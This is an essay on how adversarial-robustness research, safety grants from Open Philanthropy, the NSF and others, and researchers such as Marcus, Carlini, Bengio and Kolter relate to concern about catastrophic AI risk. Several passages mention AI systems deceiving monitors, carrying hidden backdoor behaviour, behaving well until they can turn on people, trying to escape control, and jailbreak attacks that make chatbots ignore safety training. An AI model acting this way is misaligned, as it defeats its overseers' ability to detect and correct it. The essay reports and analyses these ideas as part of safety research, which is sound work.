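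Marcus could imagine very bad outcomes. Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, a longer copy of the AFP story, reports his scenario in which people use AI to manipulate markets, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the quarrel escalates to nuclear war. He was unsure whether even that would mean extinction. He signed the pause letter although he did not share its organisers' fears, which shows that people can back strong restrictions on AI for other reasons.

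In July 2025 Marcus raised his estimate of the chance of extinction to about 3%, still below the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he wrote that until then he had thought a catastrophe likely but the death of everyone "vanishingly unlikely". People are spread across the world, genetically varied and resourceful, and he had expected someone to stop most attacks, such as those with home-made biological weapons, long before they killed everybody. He had also doubted that machines would turn malicious soon.

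Elon Musk was the reason for the change. That week Musk had released Grok 4, his company's new model, and said that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it. The model had produced antisemitic abuse and praise of Hitler, and the company's explanation suggested to Marcus that it was controlling the model by trial and error. He listed what it might take to do enormous harm, including one reckless person with influence over governments, many robots, and a "massively empowered (not necessarily very smart) AI" that nobody controlled well. Grok's abilities did not worry him, because he thought it was "a long way from AGI".

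Marcus has not moved much further. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and had just left Anthropic, warned that people might not survive the next five years. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. In *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) disagreed about the timing but called Coxon's account of how the companies think "disconcerting (and plausible)". The next day, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told readers they needn't worry about extinction by 2030. He thought superintelligence would presumably come eventually. But he argued that even a superintelligent machine that wanted to kill people would need a way to kill every one of them, and he had never seen anyone explain how it could with "nuance and sophistication".

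This is a fair demand of someone who predicts literal extinction, but it leaves out permanent loss of control, which would be a catastrophe even if most people survived. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, in the same week, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Marcus's points about geography and genes don't address this risk, because people could survive and still lose control.

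Marcus also thinks the warnings have done harm. In his view, a decade of talk about doom has mostly made the leading AI companies richer, because investors put in billions more each time someone says the technology could kill everyone. He offers no way to separate this effect from the ordinary appeal of products people pay for. In October 2026 he was still calling for regulation, saying that AI would cost lives and that companies could not be left to police themselves (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

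### From brittle models to a distant danger

Readers of this kind of criticism may conclude that because models fail on inputs unlike their training data, powerful AI must be far off and catastrophe therefore remote. Neither man has quite made that argument. Dietterich accepts that models fail this way but uses it to argue that AI is already dangerous. Marcus has argued both that models fail this way and that powerful AI must therefore be far off, though his main reasons for thinking extinction unlikely have been human resilience and machines' lack of malice. Still, the full argument resembles the one Hendrycks reported, that human-level AI must wait until robustness improves, and it would appeal to people whose daily work is making models fail.

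In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, then a language-processing researcher at New York University, examined how papers use such failures. He used "underclaiming" for scholarly claims that make the best systems look much less capable than they are. One of his main examples is a robustness result. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang automatically altered a reading-comprehension test in ways that fooled the leading systems but not people. The best system they studied fell from 81 points to 39. By 2019 a newer system scored 89 on the original test and 69 on the altered one, but Bowman noticed that researchers kept citing the 2017 figures as though they described current models. One award-winning paper cited them as evidence about "current deep learning systems" in general.

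He found the same delay elsewhere when he randomly selected ten papers analysing such models from a 2021 language-processing conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT, which Google had released in 2018. BERT did slightly worse than chance on one test of common sense, while a newer model of similar design, which researchers could have tested with the same methods, scored 96%. Someone reading widely would therefore have compared the newest models' successes with older models' failures.

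If a team builds a test to defeat a model by keeping only the questions it gets wrong, that model will score zero however good it is, and similar models will do badly too. Some questions in such tests have no clear answer, so even a careful person could score zero on a suitably chosen set. Bowman concluded that absolute scores on these tests are meaningless as measures of ability. The ANLI questions that Ren and colleagues examined come from such a test, and models did steadily better on them as their general capability rose.

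Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a model like it. He thought carelessness on these points did harm in two ways. If a company finds a biased hiring system useful, it will stop listening to researchers who say the system doesn't work, and may then ignore them when they say it discriminates. And people who underrate today's models will be badly prepared for much better ones. Bowman reviewed the main arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic and judged that none was conclusive but all had withstood straightforward attempts to refute them. He added that if the arguments were mistaken, it would be valuable for language researchers to show why, because so much money and effort was going into work based on them.

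His evidence covers what papers claim rather than what their authors believe, and he didn't ask anyone whether a paper on brittle models had made them less afraid of AI. All of it also comes from language processing. Altered pixels still often fool the best-defended image classifiers, and greater capability has not made chat models better at resisting jailbreaks. A researcher who cites those failures is not underclaiming, because current systems still have them.

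### Capable and brittle at once

The second step of the argument, that brittleness implies a long wait, has held up poorly. In 2026 models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved famous theorems, without first becoming robust. The main reason may be that a system can be very useful at a task without being reliable, as long as someone can easily check its work.

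Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only 2% of its attempts, and a computer can check each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 tries is $1-0.98^{200}\approx 98\%$. Suppose a much better model makes the right decision 98% of the time, but its job is setting drug doses, where nobody checks its decisions and errors can't be undone. The chance that it makes 200 independent decisions without a mistake is $0.98^{200}\approx 2\%$. So a model can look brilliant in the news while a much better one is unfit for a hospital. Programming is closer to the first case, because developers can test code before they use it.

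Marcus could fairly say that this supports part of what he argued in 2020. A neural network whose proofs go through a program that follows strict rules of logic is close to the hybrid of learning and reasoning he recommended. But his 2021 advice to turn attention away from large language models looks much worse, since they come up with the proofs. His forecast has also moved. According to AGI Friday's *Copium Copitatus Omnia Copium*, he has sided with an estimate that AGI is five to ten years away. Etzioni had treated 25 years as too far ahead to foresee.

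The same arithmetic gives the sceptics some support on the question of a machine that tries to escape human control. A single blunder might alert its developers, so it would be in the same position as the hospital model, and a brittle system would probably get caught. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the claim that systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. The sceptics' argument is weaker if failed attempts look like ordinary bugs, because developers would then fix each one and carry on, giving the system many more tries.

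Catastrophe might be near even if powerful AI is far off, because brittleness can cause harm directly. Marcus made that point himself in 2025, when he imagined a poorly controlled AI running a fleet of robots and said it need not be very smart. Bowman listed "alignment and robustness failures" among the possible routes to catastrophe, since a small flaw in what a highly capable system has learned about its objective could be enough. The CoinRun agent shows on a small scale how this might happen, because it could still cross gaps while heading for the wrong place.

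## The plan to win researchers with engineering problems and grants

Dietterich and Marcus want safer AI mostly for reasons that have little to do with extinction. Dan Hendrycks, who had gone into AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, had a plan for enlisting researchers with that outlook. He believed that people who never came to share his worry could do much of the necessary work, and he proposed to attract them with interesting problems. Over the same years Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI catastrophe, was paying universities to work on one of those problems, adversarial robustness.

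### A third of the field

In 2021 the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, published a comment by Hendrycks explaining the thinking behind *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. He wrote that the paper's problems would require thousands of researchers, far more than the effective altruism movement could supply. He wanted over a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and he wanted the field to take AI at least as seriously as the safety of nuclear power plants.

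Hendrycks planned to win researchers over by offering them good problems and trying to make safety work prestigious, because he did not expect philosophical arguments for alignment to persuade them. He thought research agendas concerned only with AGI would never attract enough people in time, because most academics would not consider them. He and his co-authors therefore avoided the term "AGI" and only hinted at extinction, or wrote of "permanent catastrophe".

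He wanted many more researchers to work on safety because a larger community would make safety methods cheaper, and companies would then be more likely to adopt them. Machine learning also advances through many small improvements, more than a few people devoted to preventing extinction could produce. He told those people to stop sneering at specialists in subjects such as adversarial examples, and to welcome able researchers who didn't post on their internet forums.

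### What the paper told academics

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues argued for this research mostly by citing familiar accidents and crimes. They introduced robustness with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped out a trillion dollars of share value in minutes, and with stop signs that a driver should ignore, such as one on somebody's shirt. Much like Gilmer's group, they advised researchers studying attacks to look beyond tiny pixel changes. On monitoring, they compared future AI systems to nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, whose operators need early warning of trouble, and asked for better detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

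In the newsletter, Hendrycks gave other reasons for working on the same problems.

| Problem | Main reason in the paper | Reason in the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Criminals can get malware and intruders past detectors | An AI system that tries to score well with another network will exploit that network's errors |
| Rare events | Market crashes, unusual stop signs | A powerful system that goes wrong in strange conditions could threaten human survival |
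| Detecting anomalies | Warning operators, catching new kinds of misuse | Catching engineered germs, deceptive or rogue AI, and inventions that could destroy civilisation |
| Hidden functions | An intruder wearing a certain piece of jewellery could fool a face-recognition lock | An AI system might behave well only until it could safely turn on people |

Some of the newsletter's reasons are also in the paper, but a reader would have to know what to look for. Hendrycks and colleagues explained that one network may exploit errors in another that scores it. They warned that advanced agents could learn to deceive the people monitoring them, and gave the example of simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" when observed. They also wrote that criminals might use AI to develop new weapons, and cited Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which is about inventions that would by default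 destroy the civilisation that made them. The citation was only a number in brackets, so readers had to look up the reference to find the argument about the end of civilisation.

They also reframed one of the alignment researchers' main fears, that a trained system could end up pursuing goals of its own. Hendrycks said they introduced it through systems theory because they expected readers to find that more convincing. Systems theory has long held that the parts of an organisation put their own goals first.

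In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues rated each problem. They gave adversarial robustness two marks out of three for importance, meaning that progress would directly reduce risks from "potential permanent catastrophes". They gave it the lowest mark for neglect because it was one of the ten most-studied topics at leading conferences. In the 2022 post for readers worried about extinction, Hendrycks and a co-author gave it three marks for importance, because they thought a superintelligent system would have to be highly reliable to be safe. Another reason they gave for working on it was that it helps with "safety community building efforts", so they valued it partly for the people it would attract.

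### Which parts of the plan need converts

The plan works only if engineering problems attract researchers who would not otherwise work on safety, those researchers do useful work, and people who get used to guarding against present risks become readier to guard against unfamiliar ones.

Researchers can be drawn to a safety problem without worrying about AI catastrophe. A student might choose anomaly detection because it has a clean test and few competitors, and never think about rogue AI. It is hard to show that the safety label made a difference. Hendrycks and his co-author credited "many years of community building" for the number of researchers in anomaly detection. But they also reported that the field's most cited paper had a little over 1,000 citations, while a paper on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000. Adversarial robustness, the larger field, had grown out of security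 and image recognition, mostly before Hendrycks published his plan.

Researchers can do useful work without worrying about catastrophe, as long as somebody who understands the danger chooses the problems, just as an inspector can check the welds in a nuclear plant without an opinion on the odds of a meltdown. But inspectors work to a specification, whereas academics choose their own problems, and conferences reward higher scores on existing benchmarks. A researcher who has heard only about malware has little reason to study attacks on scoring networks. Researchers kept competing on tiny pixel changes despite the paper's advice to look beyond them, and new entries were still appearing in RobustBench's rankings in 2024. It would help to convince some of the people who set the benchmarks of the danger, though most of those who use them could remain unconvinced.

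The hardest part to judge is whether concern spreads from present risks to unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks said that if researchers could not be persuaded to deal with risks that already exist, it would be harder to get them to deal with unprecedented ones. On this view, concern about existing risks makes concern about unprecedented ones easier to win, but does not necessarily lead to it.

The plan may not need to convince researchers that AI could cause a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that nobody asks for "safe bridges", only for bridges, because people expect a bridge to be safe. If AI developers came to test every model routinely for hidden abilities, a sceptic could run the tests as well as anyone. But sceptics might withdraw their support when a precaution was expensive and made sense only if the model might be plotting against its makers. A company deciding whether to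 withhold a profitable model on those grounds would need somebody involved in the decision who took the possibility seriously. Support from sceptics can therefore achieve much of what the plan aims for, but probably not all of it.

### Researchers who were already there

Bálint Gyevnár, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, reached a similar recommendation for a different reason. Hendrycks had left extinction out to recruit researchers, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argued that many of those researchers were already working on safety. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), they objected to the growing habit of treating AI safety as the study of existential risk. They thought it might drive away people who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about the field, and create resistance to safety measures among people who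 reject predictions of extinction.

To show this, they searched two databases in November 2023 for papers on AI with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They added more by following citations from 11 influential works. Of the 2,783 candidates, they kept 383 whose stated purpose included making AI safe. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers on malevolent or superintelligent AI.

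The review is good evidence that a large body of safety research does not mention extinction. It is weaker evidence of how much research does mention it, because a search for "robust" will return robustness papers, and the databases leave out most preprints and the online forums where people discuss extinction most. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledged the limits of their sources. They also read papers and did not question researchers, so they could not show that talk of extinction had put anyone off.

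A paper's stated purpose also doesn't reveal what its author cares about. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh picked two heavily cited works as examples of the largest group: the 2016 baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and the test that uses blurred and snowy photographs. Hendrycks co-wrote both while he was worried about extinction, but someone sorting papers by their introductions would count him among the engineers who didn't share that worry.

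### What silence cannot teach

The same example shows the main weakness of the engineering-first framing. A doctoral student who learned about robustness from Hendrycks's early papers would have learned about blurred photographs. If nobody mentions catastrophe, the student has no argument to accept or reject, and would have to be persuaded by something else. Hendrycks and his co-author did make the case for each problem in 2022, but on a forum for effective altruists, where many readers were already worried about catastrophe.

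Researchers who discover that a programme's organisers had a larger purpose might also feel they were recruited under false pretences. Sceptics could come to distrust the word "safety" itself, which would reduce both support for safety work and the chance of winning converts.

In defence of the plan, nobody has shown that speaking plainly works better. In Field's small experiment, a short passage warning about advanced technology barely changed opinions, so academics in 2021 might have read an explicit paper, disagreed with it and returned to their work. The silence about catastrophe also didn't have to be permanent. In 2023 Hendrycks's organisation published a one-sentence statement that named extinction, and hundreds of researchers signed it. By then ChatGPT had made the subject much easier to raise.

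Researchers who already thought of their work as safety work may have been readier to sign. A comparison of signing rates between robustness researchers and equally senior people in other specialities could test this, though signatures alone would not show that anyone had changed their mind.

### Open Philanthropy's robustness grants

In his 2014 interview with GiveWell, Dietterich said that research grants would probably interest more academics in safety, though their proposals might be hard to judge. Funding agencies at the time cared more about improving what AI systems could do than about safety. In the long run he wanted to interest the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, and he hoped its computing and social science directorates would both take part.

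Alexander Berger, the analyst who interviewed Dietterich, later became chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell. The foundation went on to do both things Dietterich had advised, though his advice may not have been the reason. It made at least 15 grants, worth about $6.0 million in all, to university groups for work on adversarial robustness and closely related security problems, and it helped to pay for an NSF programme.

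Open Philanthropy gave its fullest explanation for one of its smallest grants, $100,000 to Stanford for the cryptographer Dan Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr. The foundation thought highly of Tramèr and expected excellent work on machine learning security to be very important for AI safety. It also expected more funding for such subjects to move the field in a direction that suited its interest in reducing risks from advanced AI, and called the grant "a small nudge". Much like Hendrycks, the foundation aimed to shift a field without persuading its members of anything.

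The foundation published only a sentence or two about most of the others. Eleven of the 15 announcements describe the research as "a means to improve AI safety" without explaining how, and all 15 place it under the heading of potential risks from advanced AI. None sets out a view that recipients should hold about those risks. University staff reviewed at least eight of the announcements, so their universities could see which programme the money came from.

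Most of the recipients already specialised in robustness. Tramèr, Mądry and Wieland Brendel had worked with Carlini to break thirteen defences in 2020, Matthias Hein had helped to build AutoAttack, and Robin Jia had altered the reading-comprehension test that Bowman discussed. The grants can't have introduced these people to robustness, but they may have kept them working on it, and five went to early-career researchers who might otherwise have chosen another subject. A few grants covered more than images. Jia's included out-of-distribution generalisation, according to *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* (2021) from Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy's *Purdue University Language Model Research* concerns attacks on language models.

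| Lead researcher | University | Sum | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | Good Ventures |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Matthias Bethge | Tübingen | $575,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Berkeley, then Carnegie Mellon | $431,064 (two grants) | Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy |
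| Cihang Xie | Santa Cruz | $379,000 (two grants) | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dawn Song | Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Xiangyu Zhang | Purdue | $170,000 | Open Philanthropy |
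| Dan Boneh | Stanford | $100,000 | Open Philanthropy |

These sums are small compared with the field they were meant to influence. Xie's second grant, of $114,000, helped pay the salaries and other costs of two graduate students. If it covered them for about a year, the whole $6.0 million would pay for roughly 105 student-years, whereas Carlini's 9,000 papers took many thousands of person-years. The foundation could hardly have redirected that much research by hiring alone, although backing people whom others imitate may have had a larger effect.

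### The National Science Foundation's programme

In February 2023 the US government began to fund safety research under that name. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years for research on AI systems that developers could show to be safe "with high levels of confidence". Open Philanthropy put in $5 million. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, said that the call followed a year of negotiation and that the foundation's support had been essential. If so, people worried about catastrophe brought about a public programme that might not otherwise have existed. The NSF ran it from the computing directorate alone, without the social scientists Dietterich had wanted.

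The call resembles *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Both open with almost the same words about AI systems growing quickly, acquiring new capabilities and entering high-stakes settings. Both include research on making systems withstand extreme events and on monitoring them for anomalies. Whoever drafted the call had almost certainly read the paper. The call also contains as little about catastrophe as the paper does. The nearest thing to loss of control in the call's description of the research is a mention of systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", in a list that also includes prediction errors and crashes.

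The NSF wanted "to create a community of researchers", which was also the goal in the constituency argument. It excluded projects that would make systems safer mainly by improving their scores on standard tasks, as Hendrycks would have wanted. One LessWrong commenter noted that the rule still allowed safety work that made models more capable as a side effect.

It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so the groups that Open Philanthropy had supported could not use the programme to continue that work. The call gives no reason, but the NSF funds security research through other programmes and may have wanted to avoid overlap.

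In the first round NSF made 11 awards worth $10.9 million. A Wisconsin team would develop ways to detect unfamiliar data, and a team from Virginia Tech and Berkeley would stress-test software that helps run power systems. A University of Virginia project uses "adversarial scenarios" to find situations in which self-driving cars fail, with no attacker involved. Only one title, from Harvard, refers to the long term, and none of the 11 summaries mentions extinction or humanity losing control of AI. Critch would probably have recognised most of them as work that industry also has reason to want.

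NSF now lists the programme as archived. *Science of Safe AI*, a 2025 report from an NSF workshop that grew out of the programme, still uses engineering language. It describes the task as making systems "not only accurate and performant but also safe and trustworthy", and gives robots, chatbot users and clinicians as examples of where that matters. Two years of grants had helped to build a community with a shared subject, but the community's summary of that subject begins in much the same way as the original call.

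### Soldiers, assurance and bioweapons

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the defences against adversarial examples that the NSF left out. Its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019, supported this work because an enemy might use such examples to fool military systems. The attacker was assumed to be human, as was usual in the field. Such programmes show that much robustness research would have been funded even if nobody had worried about extinction.

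In its *SAFE AI Research Agenda* (2024), Schmidt Sciences, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, asked how users of generative AI could be confident that it was safe, and how researchers might put a number on that confidence. As an example of what researchers could already guarantee, it cited a 2019 method for certifying that no change below a certain size will alter a classifier's answer. Zico Kolter, who co-wrote that work, later received one of the grants. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*, the grant would fund research into why an attack designed for one model also works on others, an effect Szegedy's group had noticed in 2013. Schmidt Sciences' profile *Zico Kolter* says he will train a set of language models and measure how far attacks carry over between them.

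Berger and Oehlsen, leaders of Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), explained in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that nobody knew what would help when the foundation entered the field in 2015. It therefore gave academics a good deal of freedom and funded many people who disagreed about what the risks were, which Berger and Oehlsen regarded as "a feature". In 2016 the foundation had estimated at least a 10% chance that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution would arrive by 2036.

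By the time they wrote, the foundation was concentrating on catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Adversarial robustness still mattered as a way to stop users from getting at dangerous capabilities, and they gave help with designing biological weapons as an example of extreme misuse. Applicants can learn from the new account which catastrophe the funder has in mind, whereas the old announcements had only called robustness a means to improve AI safety.

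That openness could lose the foundation some support. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that they often find regulation aimed at smaller harms too restrictive. A robustness researcher whose main concern is faulty medical software might welcome the foundation's money and still oppose its policy positions.

### What recipients said afterwards

None of these funders asked recipients what they thought about catastrophe, and nobody appears to have published a study that asked them later. Only a handful of public statements exist. Dawn Song co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of people losing control of AI systems. Kolter and Mądry both later took prominent safety roles connected with OpenAI. For most of the other ten recipients, the easiest thing to find is more research on robustness, which is compatible with almost any opinion about catastrophe.

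Even the clearest cases are hard to credit to the grants. Song's article appeared after ChatGPT had alarmed many researchers whom Open Philanthropy had never funded. When Berger and Oehlsen named prominent scientists who had turned to safety work, they chose Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, none of whom is among the 13 lead researchers on the robustness grants. The foundation's fellowship programme and the NSF did support Hendrycks while he wrote *Unsolved Problems*, but he wasn't a convert because he had already been worried for years.

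Funding doesn't seem to require agreement in the other direction either. Schmidt Sciences helped pay for Kasirzadeh's part of the review that objected to equating safety with preventing extinction. The funder's agenda had asked about assurance and measurement, which a researcher can work on while wanting safety to cover the full range of harms.

A follow-up would not be difficult. An investigator could ask the lead researchers and their grant-funded students what they believed before the money arrived and what they believe now, then check the answers against any public statements they made at the time. The study would also need a comparison group, since opinions across the whole field have shifted as AI has improved. Because NSF reviewers rate proposals, the investigator could compare applicants who narrowly won an award with applicants who narrowly missed one.

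## Four robustness researchers who moved towards frontier AI risk

Four prominent robustness researchers have moved into work on frontier AI. Nicholas Carlini left Google for Anthropic. Yoshua Bengio went from studying OOD generalisation to warning that AI could cause human extinction. Zico Kolter and Aleksander Mądry, whose labs had received Open Philanthropy funding, took senior safety roles at OpenAI. Carlini and Bengio have explained what changed their minds. The public record on Kolter and Mądry consists mostly of the jobs they took, which are weaker evidence of what they believe.

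### Carlini and the limits that models crossed

Carlini joined Google in 2018, straight after his doctorate, and for several years he spent almost all his time on attacks against machine learning systems. He thought language models were research toys with no practical use, except perhaps in a narrow task such as translation. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) looked back at his talks from about 2018 to 2021 and called himself "clearly and obviously wrong". Even when Google's PaLM model could explain jokes, he had thought that was cute and wanted to hear about it again when it could do something useful.

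In 2019 Carlini argued against caution at a dinner OpenAI held in San Francisco to discuss the implications of GPT-2, an early language model. He went as Google's representative because he thought OpenAI's worries were unreasonable. GPT-2 did no damage, but Carlini (2025) wrote in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that he had been right for the wrong reasons, because GPT-2 was too incompetent to hurt anyone and he had failed to consider what later models might do.

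Carlini underestimated how far the method could go. Language models learn by predicting the next word or part of a word in a text, and he was fairly sure that a program trained this way would never write coherently for more than a few paragraphs or form any internal picture of the world. Around 2021, when other people were starting to take the models seriously, he committed himself to these limits so that he would have to admit he was wrong if the models crossed them, which they did. He also used the models himself, and in August 2024 he estimated that they made him at least 50% faster at writing code, according to a blog by the programmer Simon Willison.

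By March 2025 Carlini had replaced his earlier confidence with very wide margins of error. He would not be surprised if language models outperformed human experts at most paid mental work within three to five years, or if the best models in five years were only somewhat better and cheaper than those of 2025. He still suspected that something fundamental would stop them from improving exponentially, but admitted that he had no evidence for this. He knew of no law that limits language models the way physics rules out reaching the moon by building taller towers.

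Carlini was surprised again in February 2026, when he set 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude to work in parallel on a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working version of the Linux operating system. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, he said he had not expected anything like this so early in 2026 and that it left him "feeling uneasy". He used to test companies' products for security flaws, and he worried about programmers releasing software that nobody had checked. Even so, he expected the good uses to outweigh the bad.

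### What Carlini says about extinction

Carlini wrote *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* in the week between leaving Google and starting at Anthropic, and addressed it to himself five years earlier, when he was not worried about AI. Most of it is about harms he thinks are already happening or a few years away. Language models could make convincing fraud cheap enough to aim at everybody, and they could let a government watch its whole population without employing thousands of people who might object. He gave at least a 10% chance that US unemployment would exceed 10% within five years if nobody intervened. He also feared that an ordinary person might use a model to make a dangerous virus.

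His own speciality is one item on this list. He expected models to stay vulnerable to attack for the foreseeable future, so once companies let models take actions such as approving loans, someone would try to profit by fooling them.

Carlini used "Doom" to mean extinction or the permanent loss of human autonomy, which is close to the usual meaning of catastrophic risk. He called it "strictly less likely" than the other harms and expected it to come after them. A system able to cause Doom would need great ability and freedom from human oversight, and he thought weaker systems would do serious damage first. If he is right about the order, Doom can't be more likely than the harms that always come before it.

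Carlini's ranking does not settle how likely Doom is. Someone could give a 50% chance that at least one of its lesser harms becomes severe, and a 10% chance that, if this happens, humanity permanently loses control of AI. That person puts catastrophe at 5%, the same as the median in the AI Impacts survey, and can accept the ranking without changing that estimate.

Carlini concluded from this order that people who fear extinction should start with harms the public finds plausible, because rules made for those harms could later be extended. He named two ways this could fail. An AI system might improve itself too quickly for anyone to react to the earlier harms, which he thought unlikely. Or the harms might arrive gradually and people might get used to them. He did not dismiss the possibility that such a slow response could end in Doom.

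Carlini's plan resembles Hendrycks's hope that people who learn to guard against present risks will be readier to guard against unfamiliar ones. But Hendrycks and his co-authors left extinction out of a paper for academics, while Carlini mentions it explicitly, says how he ranks it and asks sceptics to see it as a more extreme version of what already worries them.

He took the same approach in October 2025 with the people who build the models, in a keynote at the Conference on Language Modeling. In the written version, *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025) describes handing his usual opening slide, the cat labelled as guacamole, to "Past Nicholas". He didn't regret his eight years of work on adversarial examples, but he had come to talk about something else.

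Carlini went through harms that models cause because they work well, ending with the possibility that a model would consistently act to harm people. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. He mostly disagreed with the book, but asked his audience to find grounded arguments against it instead of calling it science fiction, since a decade earlier they would have called their own current models science fiction too. He agreed that a machine better than people at everything might threaten humanity's existence, but did not know whether anyone would build one soon.

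He told the audience that he now spent about half his time on risks he would once have classed as science fiction. He described measuring how well models can carry out security attacks, and making it harder to get help with biological weapons from them. Both concern people misusing models. He said he did not know how to do effective research on models with harmful aims of their own, and encouraged anyone who did to try.

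Whether he counts as a convert depends on how worried a convert has to be. He went from thinking there was nothing to worry about to changing half of his work, but the harms he fears most still fall short of extinction. He had also helped write *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021, when by his own account he still underrated language models, so he supported safety work before he became concerned about much more capable models.

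Carlini has also met the indifference that the engineering-first framing is supposed to get around. After he gave a similar talk at a cryptography conference in 2025, a cryptographer who would rather work on "nicely scoped math proofs" asked why Carlini wanted to recruit him for a problem that cryptographers had not made. Carlini admitted he had no great answer. He was less patient with language model researchers, who had made the problem. About 80% of the papers at their conference aimed to make models better. Between 10% and 20% had something to do with safety, depending on how generously he counted, while Hendrycks had wanted more than a third.

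### Bengio and the difficulty of changing one's mind

Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. In the years before 2023 he studied why networks do badly when conditions change. One remedy he proposed was for them to learn what causes what. A network might use umbrellas to predict rain, because people carry them on rainy days, but this fails when a shop gives umbrellas away on a sunny morning. If the network had learned that rain leads people to carry umbrellas, and not the reverse, the giveaway would not mislead it.

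Bengio regarded this weakness as one of the main differences between neural networks and human intelligence. That view is a reason to think human-level AI is far away, as other robustness researchers did. He signed the same 2015 open letter on robust and beneficial AI as Dietterich, but he did not make safety the centre of his work.

That changed within months of the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023, Bengio shortened his forecast for human-level AI from several decades or more to between five and 20 years. He signed both the letter calling for a pause in training and the one-sentence statement on extinction risk.

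In an essay on his website that August, Bengio discussed why researchers find this change so hard. A scientist who has spent decades on AI believing it would help humanity has to accept that the work might contribute to a disaster, and may have to disagree publicly with friends and colleagues. People in that position tend to favour arguments that let them keep feeling good about their work, often without noticing. Hendrycks and his co-author had suspected something similar of people who make AI more capable, but Bengio was describing a difficulty he had faced himself.

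Bengio said in 2024 that he had trouble sleeping because he worried that an AI would engineer a lethal pathogen to eliminate humanity, according to The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*. He thought no other danger came close in scale. Carlini also worries about an engineered virus, but in the scenario he takes most seriously, a person rather than the AI wants to cause harm, and the model supplies the knowledge.

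Bengio then shifted his career to the problem. He chaired the International AI Safety Report, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own. His old subject is relevant to this work because of goal misgeneralisation, but he came to study that danger after he had become worried, and he became worried after a jump in what models could do.

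### Kolter and Mądry at OpenAI

Kolter is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who worked on defences with mathematical guarantees, including the 2019 certification method that Schmidt Sciences cited. In 2023 he, Carlini and others wrote *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which showed that an automatic search could get several companies' chatbots to ignore their safety training. He also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for such weaknesses.

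OpenAI appointed Zico Kolter to its board in August 2024, and the next month he became chair of its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a model's release until the company addresses the committee's concerns. As chair, he may have to decide whether to hold back a profitable model because of a danger that nobody has yet seen.

In 2025 he told the Associated Press that "we're not just talking about existential concerns here". He said the committee's job covered the whole range of safety and security problems in widely used AI, including leaks of private data, help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and effects on users' mental health. He added that very few people, even specialists, had anticipated how quickly the abilities and the risks would grow.

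The word "just" leaves room for existential concerns without giving them any particular weight. Kolter might think extinction quite likely and want the public to know that his committee also handles everyday problems, or he might think it very unlikely and want to steer the conversation elsewhere. His conduct places him among the supporters of safety work, but his public statements are not enough to class him as a convert.

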